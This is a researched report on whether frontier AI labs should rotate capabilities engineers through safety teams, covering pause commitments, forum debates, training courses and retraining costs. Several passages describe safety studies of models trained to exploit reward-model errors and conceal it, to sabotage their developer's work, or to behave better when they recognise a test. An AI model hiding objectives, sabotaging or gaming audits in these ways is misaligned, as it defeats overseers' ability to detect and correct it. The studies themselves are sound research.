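# Rotating AI capabilities staff through safety teams

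## What is being proposed, and who has proposed it?

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, could prepare for an emergency by rotating capabilities staff through safety teams. An engineer who works on making models more capable would spend a fixed period on a team that works on keeping them safe, then return to the original job. People who expect a dangerous period in AI development have argued that a lab should be able to move engineers from capabilities to safety within weeks, and a few of them have asked what the lab would have to do beforehand for the move to succeed. Rotation is a possible answer, but almost nobody has proposed it in writing. Most published proposals concern the move itself, or the pause in AI development that would prompt it.

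### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research and engineering that aims to make models more capable. It includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. It also includes the infrastructure software for both, which keeps thousands of chips working on a single training run, restarts the run when a machine fails, and delivers data where and when it is needed.

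Alignment teams try to make models behave as their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. In a typical project, researchers train a small model to have a known fault, such as deceiving its users, and then check whether a proposed method detects or removes the fault. In other projects, they look for ways to supervise a model whose work people can no longer easily check. Anthropic says its alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models.

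Interpretability teams study what happens inside a model. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, and the engineers who trained it cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers record the activity inside the model, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and alter those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The results have begun to enter routine safety checks. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that all its recent system cards, which describe how its models were tested, include evidence from interpretability.

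Evaluation teams measure whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or carry out AI research by itself. The hard part is getting the model to perform as well as it can, because a test that underestimates the model makes it seem safer than it is. For example, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, notes that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of dangerous knowledge even though it has the knowledge.

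Labs also employ safeguards teams, which build the filters and monitoring that stop customers from misusing a model. Not everyone counts all of this as safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, defines AI safety as technical work to keep future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world, and it leaves out misuse and general tests of capability. By that definition, an engineer who spent three months on misuse filters has not been on a safety team. This report counts alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation and safeguards as safety work.

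Emergency redeployment means moving many capabilities staff to safety work within days or weeks because of a danger or a pause. A pause here means a halt in training more capable models. In a conditional pause, a lab has committed in advance to halt if, for instance, its tests show a dangerous ability that it can't adequately protect against. A lab can attempt redeployment without any preparation, so the question is what preparation would add and what kind would be needed.

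### Five arrangements, one engineer

Ruth is a hypothetical engineer who maintains reinforcement-learning software at a frontier lab. Her code gives a model practice tasks, collects its attempts and sends the scores to the training process. The lab's evaluators then find that its newest model can do something the lab has no protection against, so the managers stop training.

Under a rotation programme, Ruth would have spent three months of the previous year on the alignment team, reporting to its manager and working on its problems, and then returned to her own job. On Monday she would know the team's code and people, although her knowledge would date from her last stay.

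Under cross-training without a move, she stayed in her job, took a course in alignment methods, and spent an afternoon a week repeating a published experiment on one of the lab's small models. Her own team lost less of her time than it would have in a rotation. She knows the methods, but she has never worked to the alignment team's deadlines, and its members hardly know her.

A pause role is the job a lab plans to give someone if capabilities work stops. The lab has told Ruth, for example, that she would join the group that builds tests for deception. She may have had no training for that work, but the group's leader knows how many people to expect and may have set aside tasks for them. A lab could give her both a pause role and a rotation, which would fit together naturally if they were on the same team.

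Embedding places safety staff in capabilities teams instead. An alignment researcher sits with Ruth's team and reviews the practice tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating. Ruth learns something by working next to him, but the purpose is to make the current training safer. When training stops, the lab has a safety researcher who understands Ruth's system, and Ruth partly understands his work.

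Under permanent transfer, Ruth left the capabilities team for good a year ago. By the time of the emergency, she is an ordinary member of the alignment team, so nobody needs to redeploy her. The safety team has gained one person, but the capabilities team has been short one engineer the whole year.

An argument for one of these arrangements may not support another. For example, a manager can assign pause roles in an afternoon, but we can't infer from this how disruptive it would be to send Ruth away for three months.

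### Anthropic's commitment to plan for a pause

In the policy already mentioned, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to preparing for a pause. The policy sorted models by danger into "AI Safety Levels" and set protections for each. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the scale of training that also counts improvements in method) and at least every three months. It would stop training if a model came close to the next level before that level's protections were ready.

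In an accompanying promise headed "Proactively plan for a pause in scaling", Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. It would use the time to put the missing security or other measures in place, while its partners kept access to the models they already had. It separately promised to document and test internal safety procedures, including the one for stopping a training run.

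This commitment covers plans and money but not who would do the work. The protections that Anthropic required before it would train a model at the next level, level 3, mainly concerned theft of the model. An engineer freed by such a pause would therefore probably have worked on hardening computer systems, and three months on an interpretability team would have been poor preparation for that.

*Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of company policy with government guidance, supports the company's commitment and says it is important that other companies take similar measures. It also identifies planning for a possible pause in model development as an area where companies need to coordinate.

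By May 2025 the commitment had changed form. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for several kinds of incident, including a pause in training, and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. It also promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. These measures prepare staff only a little, because such exercises can show whether a company can stop a training run but not whether the people who were running it can do anything else. The same version includes a staffing estimate, again for security. Anthropic expected that meeting its level 3 security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

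Anthropic (2026) then announced a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February of that year. The company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

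The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer includes the commitment to plan for a pause or the exercises. It does commit Anthropic to delaying development as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic's own protections do not yet match theirs. In other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing". The public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, do not include anything about moving staff in an emergency. The nearest item is a policy framework, due in January 2027, on how governments might influence the pace of AI development.

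### The LessWrong post and the replies to it

The fullest public discussion of what a lab's staff would do in a pause took place on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk publish their arguments. It began with the post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, written within about six months of when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The author admits knowing "approximately nothing" about how labs govern themselves, and assumes that the main labs have basically no plans for a conditional pause.

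The post's author worries more about loyalty than skill. A pause would most affect the people who work on the most capable models. They tend to have high status and long service, so they could rally colleagues against the decision, as OpenAI's staff had just done over Altman. They could also take their knowledge to a lab that had not paused, speeding up the development the pause was meant to slow. A lab that foresees this has a strong reason never to pause. The proposed remedies, which do not include training engineers for other work, are early warning (perhaps through an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause), a continuously updated restructuring plan so that fewer people end up without a role, paid leave for unhappy staff, a culture that honours small personal sacrifices for safety, and agreements between companies to pause together.

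The idea of redeploying staff first came up in the replies. One commenter thought the best remedy was to be ready to move everyone to safety work, because the work would then finish sooner and the lab could gradually end the pause before less careful competitors took the lead. The commenter wrote that a lab would have to plan in advance for a period of all-out safety work, and that being organisationally ready for it is "a non-trivial task".

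A commenter who replied to this favoured planning for a pause but doubted that staff could be switched quickly. Large companies have seldom moved much of their workforce to something new within days or weeks. Many did so when COVID-19 arrived, but they stood to lose much of their profits otherwise, whereas a lab unsure whether it ought to pause would have less control over its employees. The commenter suggested that every employee might have a "pause role", meaning a research project or team to join if a pause came, alongside their normal job. The commenter also noted that the work a pause requires probably depends on what caused it, so a detailed plan may not fit the pause that occurs. Anthropic's 2023 policy illustrates the difficulty, since a pause over weak security would require people with quite different skills from a pause over a deceptive model.

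Someone else thought the problem was smaller than it looked, because software companies reorganise all the time and move people between wildly different teams, sometimes a large part of the company at once. Much of the work would hardly change. The people who keep servers running or collect and clean data do not much care what the servers or data are used for. Only the researchers, a relatively small group, would face a real change, and good ones probably have ideas for safety projects that they have never prioritised.

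This is the most direct challenge to any rotation programme, because if it is right there is little to prepare. It is persuasive about servers but less so about data, since someone who selects text to make a model better at programming has to judge quality by a different standard when the aim is to catch the model deceiving people. Researchers may also have ideas for safety projects without knowing which ideas have already failed. The commenter gave no example of a company reorganising its largest research teams into an unfamiliar field, and conceded that reorganising the biggest teams is unusual.

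A further comment considered the size of the receiving team rather than the individual. The commenter wrote that safety should take a growing share of the work as labs approach the danger zone. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the safety of very advanced AI. The commenter admired the pledge and thought that 50% or more of a lab's resources would not be unreasonable later. A lab that already devotes dozens of percent of its staff and resources to safety could absorb the rest fairly easily. A lab with a tiny safety effort could not, and probably would not care enough about safety to pause in the first place. This favours permanent transfer or hiring over rotation, because the best preparation for receiving many newcomers is to have many experienced people already on the safety team.

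Some commenters doubted that labs would reach the point of choosing. One expected governments to take over the labs and continue with military uses. Another argued that a lab that pauses gives up its lead, that skilled people would be scarce only until tens of thousands more had learnt the field, and that AI able to improve itself would eventually replace them anyway. Someone writing as a member of Anthropic's staff quoted the company's commitment to plan for a pause and said its people had thought about and discussed the case in which its protections were late, but did not say what they had concluded.

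### From a plan to a target

In the later LessWrong post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, an author whom commenters call Eli describes a lab that expects to pause at some point and makes that part of its identity. Someone would sit down with each new employee and explain that the default plan is to stop AI development one day, and that the employee's shares might then lose much of their value.

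A commenter under that post wanted the lab to do something useful with the pause by devoting more than half its computing power to safety and moving more than half its capabilities researchers to meaningful safety projects. The commenter did not want those researchers to leave for a start-up or continue capabilities research that merely stops short of training a frontier model. The commenter also said that a lab nearing its own criteria for a pause should raise safety to more than 10% of its effort and plan for the pause every day, because going straight from 2% to 50% "will be chaotic and lead to lots of wasted effort".

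Others objected that this gives one organisation two conflicting jobs. One of them argued that by the time of a pause, a frontier lab will have a culture of scaling, and will have deals that would make its staff rich if they pushed on, so it will be a worse place for safety research than many others. This person said the lab should focus on maintaining the pause, and many of its researchers should work elsewhere. Supporters replied that nobody is better placed to do the urgent work than people inside frontier labs, who have the talent, the expertise and a few months' lead in working with the strongest models. Other suggestions required no retraining in safety. Capabilities engineers could work on narrow systems such as protein-folding predictors, or the lab could dismiss three quarters of its staff and support itself by running existing models for customers.

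### Irving's case for short pauses

Geoffrey Irving made the case for redeployment in terms of government policy in 2026, the same year as an employee letter on pacing AI development and OpenAI's slowdown in August. Irving did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, before he co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. In an interview with Tom Reed, he described three levels of government action. A government can build defences against biological, cyber and persuasion risks by itself. It can bring about a temporary pause when a lab is close to training a really dangerous model. Or several countries can agree on a longer slowdown.

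Irving proposed redeployment as part of the temporary pause, in which the labs would stop for at least a few months and "shift resources from capabilities to safety". His one example was that a lab could use the pause to adopt training methods that are safer but perhaps two to ten times slower, which it would never choose in the middle of a race. This example depends on computing power and time at least as much as on people, and a lab can reassign computing power without retraining anyone. Irving did not say which engineers should move, or what they should know beforehand.

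*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) is a published conversation in which a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, disagree about the value of a pause. Antra called doing the science during a pause a pipe dream, arguing that whoever defected would gain enormously, that AI is useful even when people use it in secret, that politics would make the pause nearly impossible to end, and that it would push AI systems into an adversarial stance towards people. The supporter came away more wary and thought that a pause called before any disaster was probably neither feasible nor useful, but still wanted a plan, prepared in advance, for reallocating effort from capabilities to alignment.

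### How few texts propose rotation

None of these proposals includes routine rotation. Irving, the LessWrong commenters and the supporter of a pause in the conversation with antra all want capabilities staff to switch to safety work when the time comes, and several of them want a plan for the switch. The most specific preparation any of them suggests for individual employees is the pause role, an assignment that comes with no training.

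Preparing people through practice has been proposed, but for a different problem. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines how the US government could call up outside experts in an AI emergency. The government might need them within days or weeks, but even its faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The report's most ambitious recommendation is a reserve corps of vetted specialists who would train together regularly before any crisis. The reasoning is the same as for rotation, but these reservists would already be experts in AI security and would train to work together, while Ruth would also have to learn the subject.

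### The argument in four premises

The case for training capabilities staff in advance therefore has to be pieced together from texts that each supply a part of it. It needs four premises:

1. A crisis may leave little time for safety work.
2. More skilled people on safety work would reduce the danger in that time.
3. Capabilities staff without training would start slowly.
4. A lab can afford to train them beforehand.

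The proposers argue hardest that time is short. Irving expects AI that exceeds human intelligence within roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take ten or twenty. He points out that labs already use AI-written critiques to train models on tasks with no checkable answer, and that models which are better at AI research will produce better training data for their successors. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The proposers differ on how long a pause would last. Irving speaks of a few months, while one of Eli's commenters speaks of an enormous number of people working over several years. The length makes a large difference to the value of advance training, because in a long pause people could learn on the job. If a newcomer needs, for illustration, two months to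 reach normal output, that is two thirds of a three-month pause but one eighteenth of a three-year pause.

Even people who want safety work to grow disagree about whether more staff would help. The commenter who stressed the talent and head start of lab staff gives a reason to think it would. Irving, however, holds that safety researchers at the labs have reached diminishing returns and that many of them should leave for governments or nonprofits. The two positions are compatible, because a pause would free computing power and allow projects that a lab would not take on while racing, which would give extra people more to do. Irving does not make that argument, but anyone who wants to put hundreds of engineers like Ruth on safety work would have to.

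The slow start is almost entirely an assumption, and nobody on either side offers a measurement of it. The warning about going from 2% to 50% concerns the confusion in an organisation that grows too fast, which good planning might fix without teaching anyone a new method. Only one person in these discussions, the one who pointed to reorganisations, considers how well individuals would adapt, and that person thinks they would manage.

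The four premises rest on two further assumptions. The first is that trained people will stay and agree to move, but the post on employee incentives raises the fear that they won't. Three months among alignment researchers might persuade Ruth to take their concerns seriously, but it wouldn't help the value of her shares. The second is that a lab can guess what to train people for. If the work needed during a pause depends on what caused it, training people in broad methods that serve several teams is safer than preparing them for a single project.

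The proposers discuss the cost of paid leave and of shares losing their value, both of which arise only if a pause comes, but they offer no argument about the time a rotation would take. It would take engineering time every year, even if no pause comes, as well as time from the safety researchers who do the teaching. The same months of work could go into permanent transfers, which would give a lab the larger safety team that at least one commenter thinks it needs before it can absorb anyone.

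## What would a capabilities engineer have to learn?

A capabilities engineer who joins a safety team already knows how to train a model, prepare data and find out why a large training run failed. She has usually had less practice working out why a model behaved as it did, or designing tests that measure what they appear to measure. How much this matters depends on the team, because some safety jobs are mostly engineering she already does.

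### Alignment: building a model with a known fault

Alignment researchers test their methods on deliberately faulty models, which they call "model organisms" after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download.

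The fault concerns the reward model, a second AI model that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the mistakes instead of answering well. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They continued Llama's training on documents describing 52 invented mistakes, such as a habit of giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
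2. They had the model write several answers to each prompt, scored every answer by how many of the mistakes it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring answers.
3. They trained it not to admit what it was doing.
4. They tested it on five mistakes that they had left out of step 2.

Ruth could do the first three steps almost immediately, because they closely resemble her own work on reinforcement learning. That experience would even give her an advantage. Anthropic used reinforcement learning for its original model, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose a simpler method because reinforcement learning infrastructure can be complex and has little open-source support.

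The fourth step, testing whether the model exploits mistakes it was never rewarded for exploiting, would be less familiar. If it does, it has probably learnt a general aim of pleasing the reward model. Otherwise it has only learnt a list of habits and is of little use for studying hidden aims. The researchers also trained a model simply to imitate the high-scoring answers, and it did not carry the behaviour over to the five new mistakes. Someone who looked only at the mistakes used in training could have missed this difference. Reinforcement-learning engineers meet a version of this problem when a model finds a shortcut to a high score, but they can usually fix the task and carry on, whereas an alignment researcher has to establish what the model has learnt.

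Other alignment projects need less new learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment on removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. An engineer who already filters pretraining data for quality would recognise most of the work. Anthropic has also advertised for a *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* to train models that show better moral reasoning, honesty and character. The training methods are presumably close to those used to improve a model's programming. Scoring the results is harder, because a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether an answer is honest.

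### Interpretability: checking that a finding is real

Suppose the faulty model puts chocolate in an omelette, and an interpretability researcher wants to know why. She records the model's internal activity while it writes the recipe. She applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into "features", each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. She guesses what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is most active. Alongside the features for cooking, she finds some for the mistakes of reward models. She switches those features off and on to see whether the chocolate disappears and comes back. Anthropic carried out this analysis on its original model and concluded that the features were causing the behaviour.

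Such an experiment takes a lot of engineering. Another advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, lists sample projects that include a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of model activity, and work on spreading training across many chips. The company asks for at least five to ten years of building software but only "some experience" of empirical AI research, and it counts experience with large distributed systems as an advantage. An infrastructure engineer could therefore be useful to an interpretability team early on, before she had learned to do interpretability research herself.

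Judging the results is harder, and experienced researchers get it wrong too. In an early success with the chocolate model, Anthropic's researchers gave it a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one for the mistakes of reward models. They seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model had not revealed. Later, as a control, they searched the training data for documents similar in meaning to the same sentence. This found the documents about those mistakes just as well, so the finding had not required access to the model's internals. The omelette experiment passes the same control, because searching for text similar to the recipe only turns up more recipes.

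A newcomer would have to make a habit of asking whether a simpler method would have produced the same result, and where else a feature is active. In their copy of the model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited a mistake, whether it was adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemical terms. They thought the feature promising but were unsure whether it would have led anyone to the hidden objective. Capabilities researchers already compare methods against baselines and remove components one at a time to see which matter, so they would probably pick up this habit sooner than engineers who mainly keep training runs going.

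### Evaluation: interpreting a failure

Suppose instead that Ruth's new team wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. She would build an isolated mock network, write a program to check whether the model had reached a particular file, and give the model suitable tools and many attempts. She would then read the records, and keep improving the instructions and tools and rerunning the test until further improvements made no difference.

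The software resembles the practice tasks Ruth already writes, but a broken task would only waste computing power in training, while in a safety test it could hide a dangerous ability. Each time the model failed, she would have to find out whether it lacked the ability, refused, misunderstood the instructions or ran into a fault in her software. Successes can mislead too, for instance if the model had seen the solution during training.

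An engineer could check a test by running it on models for which she already knows the correct result. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes doing this with tests written by an AI agent. Researchers ran each test on models with and without the behaviour it was meant to detect. The tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

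A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, so an evaluator cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will carry over. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how closely automated tests resemble real use. When they gave the testing system instructions, tools and code from real deployments, the average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly. Capabilities engineers could help make tests more realistic without much training, since they know what real tasks and code look like inside the lab.

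Experience matters more in reading the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, along with scores and a summary for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to sort the five models, and got all of them right. The summaries and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An engineer used to debugging large runs also knows to check individual failures as well as the average. But she would not yet know which failures matter, and in this experiment the harmless models behaved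 oddly too.

### What labs ask for, and whom they hire from inside

In late 2025 MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills their field needs. The results summarize impressions and include no counts, but they are directly relevant to redeploying capabilities staff.

According to the interviews, frontier labs treat safety research and the implementation of its results as separate jobs. An implementer might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This work requires a senior software engineer and can't be learned outside a frontier lab, so the labs fill these jobs largely from their existing engineering staff. Labs therefore already move engineers into this part of safety work and evidently find the retraining manageable.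 These are ordinary individual job changes, though, made by people who presumably wanted them.

For research jobs, the labs look for something else. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement is aimed at people who want to build and run "elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". In an older version, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, the company asked for significant engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research and familiarity with technical AI safety. Nearly every capabilities engineer would meet the first requirement, and many the second. A rotation could supply the third. All of these advertisements are Anthropic's, and other labs may want a different mixture.

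The people MATS Research interviewed also said that many applicants cannot find their way around a large production codebase, learn existing infrastructure quickly or coordinate work across teams. Applicants may not know how much care to take with code that has to last a week, compared with code that has to last for years. Ruth does all this every day, so in these respects a redeployed engineer like her would start ahead of most outside applicants.

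The interviewees thought the most essential skill, and the hardest to teach, was "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Even if a capabilities researcher has excellent taste in her own field, it is unclear how much of it would carry over to safety work. For now, most technical organisations want people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, which would suit redeployed engineers as long as somebody else had set the agenda. The interviewees also said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A manager would have the same difficulty judging an engineer after a three-month rotation.

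### Courses and fellowships

The shortest training available is Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, a 75-minute series of recorded talks with two three-minute exercises, meant for students, researchers and professionals. A little under half an hour covers why an advanced AI might pursue goals that nobody intended, and about the same amount of time covers Google DeepMind's technical approach. The rest is mostly about governance and company practice. Interpretability gets five minutes and dangerous-capability evaluation gets seven. After the course, Ruth could follow a conversation on the alignment team, but she would not have done any of the team's work.

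ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a practical four-to-five-week course in London. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they take a coding test and an interview. The ninth course, in October and November 2026, had about 30 places. It began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week building a small language model and studying its internals, a week on reinforcement learning, a week building evaluations and a week on a project of their own. Much of the work is pair programming.

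Ruth could skip the optional week, and she probably knows enough reinforcement learning to skip that week too. A version for a lab's own engineers might therefore take about three weeks, and it could be spread out. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in cities across Asia and the Pacific, to people with full-time jobs or courses. Of 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked, nine had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year.

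In a fellowship, people do real research under a mentor instead of exercises. MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* ran for ten weeks and was open to technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Of the fellows who finished before 2025, 80% now work in AI safety or security.

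The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one to develop with their mentors. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

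MATS fellows are very unlike the typical staff of a frontier lab. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Everyone who applied wanted to do this work, and MATS picked those it thought most likely to succeed. A lab that moved its engineers in an emergency would have to take some who had no interest in safety. But lab engineers train models for a living, which many fellows have never done.

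The outcome figures also count jobs and papers, which depend on more than skill. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from engaged and successful people. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. An engineer who already works at a frontier lab has little use for the last three.

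### The auditing game as a practical exam

A lab would want better evidence of an engineer's learning than attendance. It could use the blind auditing game for which Anthropic built its original chocolate-loving model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The group that trained the model kept its fault secret. Four teams of researchers then investigated it, knowing only that something might be wrong. The organisers later told each team about one of the model's odd behaviours and asked for its cause and any other bad behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to identify all 52 behaviours and attribute them to the mistakes of reward models.

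VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes four teams that audited a model. The three that succeeded had the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and a sample of its training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model messages. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits. On the best team, a single researcher found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes. Once a team had those documents, it could read the list of mistakes in them or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

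The game is attractive as an exam because the examiners know the answer and a candidate cannot find it by repeating course material. Anthropic compares it to the capture-the-flag contests in which security specialists practise. A lab would need a new version, because Anthropic has published the answer to the original. Access to the training data also made the game easier than a real audit might be, because a few documents explained the entire fault. A candidate could have found them with a text search and passed without understanding the model's internals. Withholding the data might make the exam too hard, since the team without it failed. Four teams are too few to settle this, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing them.

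The open-source replication would save a lab much of the work of setting a new exam. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described building the first model as a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project". Sheshadri and colleagues have released their model and data, and an examiner could repeat their procedure with a new set of invented mistakes. Their copy is harder to expose through conversation than the original. Two questioning methods that revealed the original's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the copy. But the researchers did not run a game with human teams, so a newcomer's result can't be compared with a pass rate for experienced researchers.

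To examine many engineers, a lab would also need many different models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are much harder to detect than others. Ordinary conversation reveals a model that flatters its users, but often fails to reveal one that misbehaves only in particular circumstances. The set has mainly been used to test AI agents. With no special tools, an agent included the right behaviour among up to ten guesses about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this above 50%. On the original game, an earlier agent from Anthropic succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies pooled their findings. Newer agents probably do better, so an exam that allowed them, as a real audit would, might end up grading the agent rather than the engineer. The agents in *AuditBench* often saw the right evidence but failed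 to recognise its importance, so an exam could give candidates an agent's findings and grade the conclusions they draw.

It should also include some models with nothing wrong, as Treutlein and colleagues did. Otherwise, a candidate who suspects every model will score well. Before relying on the exam, the lab could give it to its alignment team and to engineers with no safety training. If both groups did equally well, the exam would be measuring general ability. Even a good version would test only auditing, and would be weak evidence of whether someone could build an evaluation or run an interpretability pipeline.

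### Roles by amount of retraining

The estimates below are rough judgements based on the advertisements, interviews and courses, since no lab appears to have published measurements of how its engineers learn these jobs. "Little" means learning a team's code and tools. "Moderate" means something like a shortened ARENA course and a supervised project. "Much" means months of supervised research, as in a fellowship. All the estimates are for an engineer who starts soon after training, before the skills fade.

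| Safety role | Capabilities staff who would fit best | What they would still have to learn | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments and collecting model activity for researchers | Infrastructure engineers | The team's tools and what its researchers need | Little |
| Building safeguards into products | Senior engineers who know the production systems | Which misuse matters most, and how to block it without blocking harmless requests | Little to moderate |
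| Removing dangerous material from pretraining data | Pretraining data engineers | What counts as dangerous, and how to test whether the model still has the knowledge | Little to moderate |
| Training models to be more honest | Reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning engineers | How to tell a real change in the model from a better score | Moderate |
| Building dangerous-capability evaluations | Engineers who write reinforcement-learning tasks, such as Ruth | How to get a model's best performance, explain its failures and allow for its recognising a test | Moderate |
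| Interpretability research | Pretraining researchers | The methods, and the controls that expose a false finding | Much |
| Auditing models for hidden objectives | Researchers who study why models fail | Which odd behaviours matter, and how to confirm a suspected cause | Much |
| Choosing what a safety team should study | Very few | Research taste in safety, which no short course claims to teach | More than a fellowship |

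## How much sooner would trained staff be useful?

In an emergency, a safety team would have to teach newcomers when it could least spare the time. The value of preparing them in advance depends on how long they need to reach normal output (ramp-up time) and what share of an experienced colleague's time each of them takes up (mentor load). No lab appears to have published either figure, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software teams.

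### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his 1975 book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, he attributed this to the time spent on training and communication.

Somebody has to teach each newcomer the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes an example from Brooks in which one experienced engineer spends a month training two recruits, which uses up three person-months that nobody had planned for.

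If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so communication grows faster than the team. A team of 60 has 1,770 pairs, and a team of 360 has 64,620, which is more than 36 times as many for six times the people. A sensible manager would divide a team of 360 into smaller groups. With 36 groups of ten, and only the group leaders coordinating between groups, there would be 2,250 pairs. A lab can therefore avoid most of the extra communication by planning the groups in advance, and pause roles would help with that. Every newcomer would still need someone to learn from.

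Brooks never meant the law to be exact. Twenty years later he called it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth", according to *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999). The article also cites a British study in which about half the managers of badly overrunning projects had tried to rescue them by adding staff.

Later simulations show when the law is likely to hold. In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) varied how much of a project's work had to be done in sequence. Adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the project only when enough of the work was sequential, and it mattered how early the people arrived. Thirty engineers could build tests for thirty dangerous abilities at the same time, but they would find it harder to share an investigation into why one model deceives people, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Brooks made the same point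 about debugging.

Simulations only calculate the consequences of their designers' assumptions about learning, and those consequences can be large. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid found that differences in how fast staff leave, arrive and settle in could add 40 to 60% to a simulated project's cost and duration.

Data from real projects mostly point the same way. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote et al., 2022) examines 201 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and finds that output per person fell as teams grew, although much of the variation had other causes. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeats the analysis with four software tools and finds a negative relationship with each. However, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) defends evidence that open-source output can grow faster than the team. One side of this dispute had sampled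 popular projects with more than 50 active developers, while the other had chosen projects at random.

QSM, a company that sells project-estimation software, found that large teams did not finish notably later than average but did worse on quality and cost. For an evaluation team, avoiding delay would not make up for lower quality, because a faulty test can leave a dangerous ability undetected.

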